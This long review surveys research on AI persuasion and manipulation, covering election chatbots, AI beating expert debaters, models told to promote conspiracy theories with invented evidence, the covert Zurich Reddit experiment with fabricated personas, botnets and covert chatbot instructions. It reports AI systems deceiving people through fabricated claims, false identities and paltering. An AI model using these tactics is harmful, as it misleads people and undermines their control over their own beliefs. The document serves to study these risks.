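The other December study, by Hause Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, tested chatbots that argued for election candidates. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans each had a short conversation with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to be respectful and stick to facts. Participants knew it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

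Conversations about policy had the clearest effects. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, as Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*. That is about four times the effect of video advertisements that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by less. Waldron gives 1.51 points, while Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

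Chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland, where 1,530 and 2,118 people took part before national elections in 2025. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, Rand said that about one in ten respondents there changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. The effect was also large, at roughly 10 to 14 points according to Smithsonian Magazine, when about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. A likely reason for these differences is that Americans already had firm opinions about Trump and Harris, while fewer had thought much about psychedelics.

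Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect remained after a month. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

When the researchers barred the chatbot from using facts and data in these conversations, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. The experiments with DebunkBot had produced a similar result for conspiracy theories.

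In all three countries, chatbots that argued for the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for the opponent. An AI checked the claims, but the researchers had compared its judgements with those of professional fact-checkers, and politically balanced groups of ordinary people confirmed the pattern. According to Waldron, Gordon Pennycook, another of the researchers, thinks the pattern mirrors social media, where users on the right share more inaccurate information. The models may have learned the difference from such text. The researchers did not test this explanation, and some of the difference could come from the particular candidates.

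An operator who gave both sides' chatbots the same instructions would therefore still expose one side's audience to more falsehoods. This is a problem for anyone who defines neutrality as applying the same rule to everyone, because the models were all instructed to be factual but made more false claims for one side.

### AI against champion debaters

Neither December study compared AI with skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either an AI or a human, without being told which. The AI models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, all newer than those in the *Science* study.

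The humans had strong incentives, including prizes of up to £1,000 for the best experts. The tournament winners had come through four rounds against more than 1,000 competitors. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals for everyone and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
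|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

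The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues limited one version of it to about the debaters' message length and writing speed. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in less than a second. With the limits, the AI's persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it tied with the debaters.

The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a conversation about an unrelated topic, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. However, participants were giving away small sums they had just earned, and the canvassers had to work by text.

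These effects faded a good deal. In September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, 2,782 participants rated the proposals again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. All these people had also agreed to have a conversation for pay. In a trial closer to everyday use (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*), eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one openly persuasive conversation.

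### Is it the quantity of information?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it can deliver. In their 2026 experiments, the unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers controlled for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI and humans.

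Participants' ratings fit this explanation. When the researchers restricted the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people felt they had learned fell the most, by about 12 points each. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. If the AI's charm or patience explained its persuasiveness, we would expect the opposite pattern.

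The experiment does not isolate the effect of information, though, because the restriction changed the replies' length, speed and number of claims together. It also made the AI seem more human. An instant 294-word reply obviously comes from a machine, and some participants may have deferred to it for that reason.

The number of claims also doesn't easily explain how persuasive the coached debaters were. Coaching raised their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of fewer than five. The restricted AI made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose better ones. Quantity can explain why an AI that writes without limits is more persuasive than they are, but skill still seems to matter when both sides write at the same speed.

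Information also explains changes of opinion better than it explains actions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. They found no correlation between how much a conversation changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour. An operator who wants signatures may therefore need a different approach from one who wants agreement. The AI that raised donations, for example, had instructions to explain what an individual gift would achieve.

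### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most political positions are neither true nor false, so these contests cannot show whether it is easier to persuade people of the truth than of falsehoods. To test this, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) adapted the DebunkBot method so that an LLM could argue for conspiracy theories as well as against them (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*).

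In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a theory they were unsure about, having rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. The researchers chose undecided people because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. They then randomly assigned the LLM to promote or debunk the theory. When they checked the theories from the first three experiments, they found 91% false and 2% true.

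| Model | Rise in belief when told to promote the theory (points) | Fall in belief when told to debunk it (points) | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
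| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

The models were allowed to invent evidence except where noted in the table. For both unrestricted versions of GPT-4o, the difference between promoting and debunking was small enough to be due to chance. OpenAI's standard safeguards made almost no difference, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them.

The three newer models in the table were more persuasive than GPT-4o in both directions. Gemini lowered belief more than it raised it, but Claude and Grok did the opposite, so truth had no consistent advantage across models. Gemini made false claims more than twice as often as Claude but raised belief by less. With only three models, this shows only that a model can have a large effect without making false claims often.

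People also seemed to like the AI that misled them. In the experiment without safeguards, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the AI promoted a theory and by 0.37 after it debunked one. Participants rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger, newer to them and less adversarial than the debunking AI's, and did not find it more biased. Costello and colleagues suggest this is because the promoting AI affirmed a theory people already found partly plausible, while the debunking AI had to challenge them.

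The difference in trust was small, and with standard GPT-4o it was not quite significant. In an analysis that pools all four experiments and includes only models that followed their instructions, the debunking AI was rated higher and trusted more, which conflicts with the paper's main account. The evidence that deception earns extra trust is therefore doubtful, but there is better evidence that it did not reduce trust in the AI in the short term.

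### Corrections, accuracy rules and refusals

One participant thought it about as likely as not that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o gave them invented evidence for this, their confidence rose from 49 to 99. It fell to 10 after a second conversation, in which another copy of the model rebutted the false claims.

That case was extreme, but corrections also reduced belief on average. After the model without safeguards had promoted a theory, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. After standard GPT-4o had promoted one, the correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to 3.2 points below its starting level.

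The conditions were unusually favourable for correction. Participants first read that the AI might have deceived them, and the correcting model had the full transcript, so it could answer every false claim at once. Someone misled by a chatbot at home may never find out. The study also gives no evidence that a correction would work as well after someone had spent months repeating the claim to friends.

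A simpler remedy is to require accuracy from the start. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o that it "must always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. As the table shows, promotion lost about three fifths of its effect, while debunking did not become significantly weaker. An accuracy rule may therefore reduce persuasion only slightly for an operator whose case is sound. This part of the study was exploratory, but the difference is large.

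The rule worked partly because the model did not promote the theory in about 15% of conversations. Often it began to present facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those 15% of conversations. Across all conversations it rose by 4.6 points on average, so it must have risen by nearly 8 points in the remaining ones.

GPT-5.2 behaved similarly without any accuracy rule. It had the same permission to lie as Claude, Gemini and Grok, but it promoted the theory in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and belief in the theories fell by 14.0 points among people it was supposed to convince. Companies have since replaced all four models, so these figures are not a ranking of their current products. They show that a capable model can resist such instructions, and that most developers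 had not built theirs to do so.

An operator who wants to deceive people can avoid this protection by choosing another model. The accuracy instruction is even easier to remove because it is a few lines in the prompt. Its effect also depends on the operator's other instructions. The models in the *Science* study had instructions to present high-quality facts, but their accuracy fell when they presented many facts.

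### Misleading people with true statements

Belief rose by nearly 8 points under the accuracy rule, even though few claims in those conversations were false. Without the rule, promotion by standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations, almost the same as its overall average.

Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose the town Martin mentioned had 60 burglaries in the year before refugees arrived and 59 in the year after. By chance, three happened in the month before they arrived and six in the month after. A chatbot could tell Martin that burglaries doubled within a month, that police have solved few of them, and that a shopkeeper near the refugees' hostel has just installed an alarm. All of this could be true, and he would reasonably conclude that refugees had made the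 town less safe.

A fact-checker who took the statements one at a time would approve each of them, but they are misleading because the annual figures are missing. The hostel's supporters could do the same by quoting the annual total and leaving out a real increase on one street. Selecting facts is only one way to mislead. *JANUS* (2026), a test of how LLMs distort facts to suit a goal, draws on older research showing that equivalent descriptions can lead to different judgements, and that the order of arguments and the precision of numbers also affect interpretation.

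To prevent this, an accuracy rule would have to cover the conclusion as well as the individual claims. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that a model can apply something like this rule to well-known conspiracy theories, where the truth is rarely in serious doubt. Applying it to a question such as whether the hostel will make the town less safe is much harder, because the operator would have to decide which conclusion the evidence supports and which omissions matter. Leaving those decisions to the model is risky, because chatbots that argue for different candidates are not equally accurate.

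### Does truth have an advantage?

There is a good argument that conversational AI should be more persuasive when it argues for true claims than for false ones. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and people can often tell a strong argument from a weak one. If AI makes arguments very easy to produce, their quality could matter more.

But a claim's falsity can make it less persuasive only if people notice it. In the 2026 contests between AI and humans, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether participants felt that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The partisan fact-checking bots that He and colleagues built likewise lowered trust in true headlines about as much as in false ones.

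*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested persuasion on questions that have a definite answer. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an LLM that argued for a right or wrong answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust an assistant that had been right far more than one that had been wrong (67% of the time compared with 21%). Without this feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident in their own answers.

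These questions were deliberately difficult, so people knew little that could help them resist a wrong answer. Martin is in much the same position with his burglary figures, unless he looks them up. The experiments are consistent with two conclusions reported in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. The political scientist Ethan Porter welcomes the evidence that people accept facts that conflict with their beliefs, and the philosopher Adina Roskies adds that apparent facts sway people "regardless of their accuracy".

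Costello and colleagues did find some advantages for truth. Debunking produced more large changes of mind than promotion did. With the model whose safeguards they had removed, 16% of the debunking group moved at least 40 points in the intended direction, compared with 7% of the promotion group. The averages were similar because promotion more often produced small changes.

Debunking and promotion differed most clearly in how they affected what people would say in public. Before and after talking to one of the four newer models, 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the share who would probably publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. After promotion by Claude or Grok, the share who would publish a supportive post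 rose by less than 9 points, which was not quite significant. Gemini's promotion had no clear effect.

When the model followed its instructions, debunking conspiracy theories changed what people posted about three times as much as promoting them did, although both changed private belief almost equally. People may be more careful about what they post because sharing a falsehood could damage their reputation. Debunking also reduced sharing among people whose belief had not fallen.

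If people behave this way on real platforms, falsehoods that spread through private conversations with AI would reach fewer others than the changes in belief suggest. But the participants published nothing, and someone who already belongs to a community of believers might gain status by sharing a theory. The participants' caution would also not stop a propagandist from publishing the posts from fake accounts.

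## How have persuasive AI accounts been used covertly, and what have they achieved?

A propagandist with fake accounts can use AI to persuade people who haven't agreed to talk to an AI and don't know they are doing so. The software can join existing discussions under any name and with any life story. In the best-documented case, university researchers did this on Reddit for four months and reported that no user of the forum suspected it. The covert political campaigns that investigators have exposed reached few real people, but a successful campaign would also be the hardest to find.

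### The Zurich experiment

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their view, they award its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post comments written by LLMs on the forum, without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit. The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

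The researchers have not made their names public. They described their method in an unpublished summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). A model first discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. Chance then assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply:

- a generic reply, based only on the post
- a personalised reply, for which another model read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics
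- a "community aligned" reply, from a model fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas in the past

The system wrote 16 candidate replies to each post, and an LLM chose the best in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts then posted the winner, typically after about 15 minutes. The researchers say they read every comment before it appeared.

The instructions for the model that profiled users falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data". The instructions appear in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

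The accounts also claimed invented identities and experiences. One claimed to be a male survivor of sexual assault, and another claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy. Others posed as a trauma counsellor and as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used an LLM to classify 1,532 of the comments, which the moderators had released. Of these, 43% claimed a social, professional or personal identity, and 65% appealed to first-hand experience. If the three kinds of reply were about equally common, only a third of the comments were personalised, so the personalised replies cannot account for all the invented identities.

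### Why the results are hard to interpret

The researchers reported these success rates.

| Author of the comment | Comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

The AI comments seem to have been three to six times as persuasive as the human ones. But people chose which posts to answer rather than being assigned them at random, and the human figure includes everyone who commented directly on a post, even those who wrote one careless line. The AI comments had a median length of 226 words, and each was chosen over 15 alternatives. The researchers also compared the AI with individual users, and the personalised version did better than 99% of them. That comparison is more informative, but those users also chose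 which posts to answer.

The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that somebody later deleted, which left 478. If people were more likely to delete a post when nobody had changed their mind, the remaining posts would overstate how persuasive the AI was. Assuming three groups of equal size, the reported rates correspond to about 70 deltas. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the overall AI rate would be 6.6%, still above the human rate but well below 18%.

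The sample is also too small to show whether profiling users helped. The personalised version's lead over the generic one amounts to about two deltas.

A delta is weak evidence of a lasting change of mind. People award deltas in public, on a forum where doing so is good manners, and sometimes for a change on a minor point. Nobody asked the posters a month later what they thought. The posters had also invited counterarguments, unlike Martin when he commented on the hostel.

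The experiment also cannot separate the effect of good arguments from the effect of lies. A human who falsely claimed to have survived an assault might also have earned more deltas than an honest one. The released comments are not labeled with the version of the system that wrote them, so outsiders cannot check whether the fabrications made a difference. Jaidka and Ahmed counted tactics but did not test which ones worked.

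In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) considers the experiment more realistic than most because it was unethical, since people who use AI to deceive others will also lie. This is a good reason to study what the accounts did, but it doesn't make their success rate more reliable.

### How the moderators, Reddit and the university reacted

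The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had collected their data. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum's users about the experiment on 26 April. They called it psychological manipulation, demanded a public apology and asked the university to prevent publication. They also pointed out that they often help researchers who ask first, and that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without involving its users.

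The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments and apologised. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule, and that telling people would have made the study impossible. They also said that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. But The Decoder reports that one account had argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

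Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the researchers and the university. A spokesperson told Research Live that Reddit had since improved its automated detection (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

The university's ethics committee had given the researchers non-binding advice to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. After the complaint, the committee gave the project's leader a formal warning, but the university judged the risks minimal and refused to block publication. "Suppressing publication is not proportionate", it wrote, in a reply quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The researchers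 then chose not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

### Networks of fake accounts

In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media described a network of more than a thousand fake Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT. The accounts posted machine-written text and stolen pictures, and replied to and shared each other's posts. They promoted dubious cryptocurrency and news websites, so the operator probably wanted money. The paper, *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, reports that the best software for recognising AI-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones. Their pattern of coordination exposed them, so an operator who avoided that pattern would have been harder to catch.

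State-linked campaigns have also used ChatGPT. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on influence operations run from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026) notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli also cites an investigation in which the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China.

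| Case | Operator | Method | Known reach | Evidence that it changed minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/ChangeMyView | University researchers | AI comments with invented identities | 1,783 comments | 137 deltas, with no fair comparison |
| Twitter botnet | Unidentified, probably commercial | AI posts, stolen pictures, mutual replies | Over 1,000 accounts | None |
| First OpenAI report | Five separate influence operations | AI posts and replies | Little or no real audience | None |
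| Chip exports | Unidentified | Fake accounts repeating one side's arguments | Hundreds of accounts | None |

These cases are a poor guide to how common covert accounts are. Investigators found the botnet because its accounts behaved alike, and OpenAI can only report on people who use its models. Anyone can run an open model on their own computers without a company monitoring how they use it.

### The warning about swarms

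Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2026 of "malicious AI swarms", a more capable threat than these networks. Each persona in a swarm has a lasting identity and remembers its earlier exchanges. The personas work towards a common goal while writing in different styles, adjust to how people respond, and need little human supervision. The main danger is that they could make a fringe opinion look like the view of a large and varied group of people.

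This is a forecast, but researchers have already observed parts of it. The Twitter botnet was large and coordinated, but it advertised websites. The Zurich accounts had believable personas and could tailor replies to individual readers, but people checked each comment, and the accounts hardly ever appeared together. Their 1,532 released comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so they did not look like a crowd.

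None of the four cases combines all the features of a swarm. Combining those features would probably not require a technical breakthrough, so the forecast is plausible as a description of what operators will be able to build. But the warning does not measure whether a swarm would change many people's opinions.

### A chatbot with secret instructions

A company that runs a popular chatbot could influence people without fake accounts. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated topics such as baseball. This was too blatant to stay secret, but Velez and colleagues tested a subtler approach in the experiment mentioned earlier.

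Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features of commercial ones and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they gave some participants a version with secret instructions to argue against each person's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, but to raise the subject only when it fitted the conversation. They chose this policy because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up easily in discussions of jobs or money.

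The opportunities were rarer than the researchers had expected. After five weeks, only a third of this group had seen the policy mentioned. The researchers then added economics news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home screen, but 40% of the group still never encountered the policy. It came up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

The resulting shift was 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), or only 0.05 points on a five-point scale. This was about a tenth of the effect of the one openly persuasive conversation that other participants had at the end.

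The rarity of persuasion attempts explains only part of this gap. Among people whom the chatbot tried to persuade at least once, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Even with this mild attempt, participants whose chatbot had secret instructions were more likely than the control group to feel that it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. These differences were small, at 0.12 to 0.14 points on five-point scales, and participants did not use the chatbot significantly less during the experiment. A company whose chatbot argued more forcefully might persuade more people, but more people would also notice the attempt.

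The experiment would probably have found a smaller effect on a more divisive issue. But the effect could be larger outside a study, because participants knew they were in one and might meet persuasive material, which may have put them on guard. It could also be larger if a company trained its model to persuade, since the researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions.

### The dispute over effects in the wild

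Tadepalli argues that if AI is as persuasive as the experiments suggest, and every campaign and intelligence agency can use it, its effects should be visible by now. The evidence comes from the failed influence operations and the US midterm elections of November 2026.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is only weak evidence that the advertisements didn't work, because nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them. Advertisements also lack the conversation that made AI so persuasive in the experiments.

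A few campaigns used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. In one of them, only 1.7% of the voters contacted replied, and between 10% and 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters contacted, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations.

Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, gives a reason for such figures in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is hard, and changing an opinion they have already formed is harder. Outside paid experiments, people can ignore the message, distrust its source, or hear the opposite from a friend the next day.

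These limits also affect the cost of persuasion. Zhongren Chen and colleagues compared chatbots running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with short videos of a human advocate. Their first experiment, on immigration policy, involved 5,150 people and found the two about equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. The researchers estimated that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $75 per voter persuaded, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. But *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that they also found traditional methods currently scale better.

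A lower price doesn't help much if few people will talk to the chatbot. If one conversation in ten changes a vote, as Rand reported for Canada and Poland, a campaign that wants to change 10,000 votes needs 100,000 conversations. With a response rate of 1.7%, it would have to contact about 5.9 million voters, even if everybody who replied had a full conversation. Buying more television slots is easier. Chen and colleagues' model is old, and a more persuasive model would reduce the number of conversations needed, but it wouldn't make people more willing to start a conversation.

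Covert accounts can avoid part of this problem because they post where people are already reading. The two hundred silent readers under the hostel article did not choose to talk to a chatbot, but they would see its comments. Each comment would be a short message among many others, though, and short messages persuade less than conversations. Pretending to be human would give an operator access to readers, but it may not make the AI much more persuasive. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, a chatbot that posed as a human was no more persuasive than one that identified itself as an AI.

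Linch weighs the same evidence and places current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include deception and building relationships. This estimate is lower than the experiments suggest because Linch gives more weight to the lack of visible effects in the world.

### Would anyone notice a successful campaign?

One objection to Tadepalli is that most known operations are failures because failures are easier to detect. The Zurich accounts argued with people for four months on a forum full of experienced debaters, and the moderators learned about them only because the researchers told them, which an intelligence agency would not have done.

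Facciani (2026), in *The Russian Bots Didn't Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?*, explains that platforms have restricted researchers' access to data over the past few years, so it is now difficult to prove or rule out claims about fake accounts.

Election results cannot show whether a covert campaign changed the vote. If polls can be wrong by four points for ordinary reasons, a one-point shift caused by a campaign would be indistinguishable from polling error, even though it could decide a close race.

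The weakness of this reply is that someone who believes in hidden manipulation could use it to explain away any lack of evidence. The experiment by Velez and colleagues avoids this problem because the researchers knew exactly who had received the secret arguments, and they still found only a small effect. It tested one chatbot on one issue, so it is weak evidence about networks of fake accounts. But together with the low response rates, it makes large hidden shifts in opinion unlikely, though small ones could be happening without anyone being able to measure them.

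### False crowds

Fake accounts can do damage even if nobody finds their arguments convincing. Suppose twelve people from the town comment on the hostel, six in favour and six against. An operator adds 18 accounts that oppose it. Readers now see 24 opponents out of 30, or 80%, in a town that is evenly divided. Some supporters may decide that speaking up is hopeless. A councillor who reads the comments may conclude that the hostel has no public support.

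The accounts could have this effect even if all their posts were badly written, because readers respond to the number of opponents. LLMs make such a crowd more convincing because they can give each account its own style and reason for objecting. The crowd would be especially harmful to people like Leyla, who may already take onlookers' silence as agreement with an attack.

The botnet that Yang and Menczer analysed replied to its own posts and shared them, which is how an operator would start to make a view look more widely held than it is. No documented case includes a measurement of whether this misled readers about public opinion, so the size of the effect is unknown.

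### Taking opponents for bots

As people learn that some accounts are fake, they may start to suspect real ones. A 2023 Indiana University study, *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity*, found that people had trouble telling real from artificial activity but overrated their ability to do so. They also overestimated how common bots were and thought bots influenced other people more than themselves. The Ukrainian news site Texty, in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none"), says the word "bot" is vague enough to cover spammers, fake profiles and fully automated accounts. Someone can therefore dismiss an opponent as a bot instead of answering their argument.

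In October 2026, a rumour spread that Ukrainian drone strikes on three data centres of the Russian company Yandex had silenced hostile accounts on social media. Several research teams looked for a drop in the political posts that had supposedly gone quiet and found none. Many users had reported that hostile replies had vanished, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said that it felt easier to breathe on social media. A widely shared chart did show automated traffic from Yandex falling almost to zero, but according to Facciani, that traffic came mostly from programs that index websites for search engines. A graphic showing a supposed 56% fall in activity around Germany's far-right AfD party was AI-generated.

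Renée DiResta, an online manipulation researcher quoted by Texty, thinks the story attracted people partly because it supported the comforting belief that their political opponents are not real.

### What suspicion does to open counter-speech

If Jonas politely gives Martin the police figures with a source, Martin can now answer that Jonas is a bot, and Jonas has no easy way to prove otherwise. Using a drafting aid could make this worse, because his reply might sound like AI and resemble those of other volunteers who use the same tool. Groups such as #jagärhär, whose members answer hateful posts together, also coordinate their accounts as botnets do, and coordination is what exposed the network on Twitter. A crude detector could flag the volunteers, and their opponents could report them as fake.

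An openly labelled bot avoids the accusation of posing as a human, but readers may still suspect it of working with hidden accounts that support it. It may also be unwelcome whatever it writes, since some online communities have reacted to AI accounts by banning all bots, as the University of Melbourne's Pursuit describes in *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*. Such bans exclude honest counter-speech as well as propaganda, and propagandists are more likely to ignore them.

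Counter-speech researchers have contributed to this problem, including Bär and colleagues, who used disguised accounts on X. After the Zurich experiment, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked about r/ChangeMyView: "Are people going to trust that they aren't engaging with bots?" The forum had been a rare place where people went to have their opinions challenged, and its usefulness depended on that trust.

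Some evidence suggests that, once a conversation has begun, a persuader loses little by being open about using AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an LLM argued with participants about matters such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less than those who believed they were talking to a person, and were persuaded more. Many people thought an AI could not change its mind, so they saw little point in arguing with it. However, exercise times are a much less contentious subject than refugees, and participants had no reason to think that the AI belonged to the other side.

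## What separates persuasion from manipulation, and which safeguards help?

A bot that openly calls itself a bot can still give Martin false burglary figures or frighten him into silence. Whether it is acceptable for the bot to try to change his mind also depends on what it tells him, who runs it and how it influences him. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several ways to distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and some of the replies tested in experiments count as manipulation under one account but not under another.

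### Four accounts of manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) draws on philosophy to define manipulation by AI. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken people's control over their own decisions. El-Sayed and colleagues call both persuasion, but other writers use the word only for the rational kind, which makes the contrast with manipulation clearer.

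On the simplest account, manipulation is deception, which means causing false beliefs in order to achieve something. Deception includes paltering, where every statement is true but the overall impression is false. But people can manipulate without deceiving. A fundraiser who makes a lonely man feel guilty until he donates may not have told him anything false.

Another account, from the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, concerns how influence works. She distinguishes influence that bypasses reason, because the person is unaware of it, from influence that counters reason by stirring emotions or desires that conflict with the person's judgement. Appeals to emotion do not always counter reason. El-Sayed and colleagues accept that good reasoning takes relevant feelings into account, so asking Martin to imagine how Leyla feels when she reads his comment can give him a legitimate reason to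 delete it.

Daniel Susser and colleagues describe manipulation as secretly exploiting weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Suppose a bot learns from Martin's old posts that he is afraid of losing his flat, and hints that refugees will get it. The problem is that the bot exploits his fear, not that it tailors its message to him. El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in personalisation. It can also help a chatbot like DebunkBot respond to a person's actual reasons for a belief.

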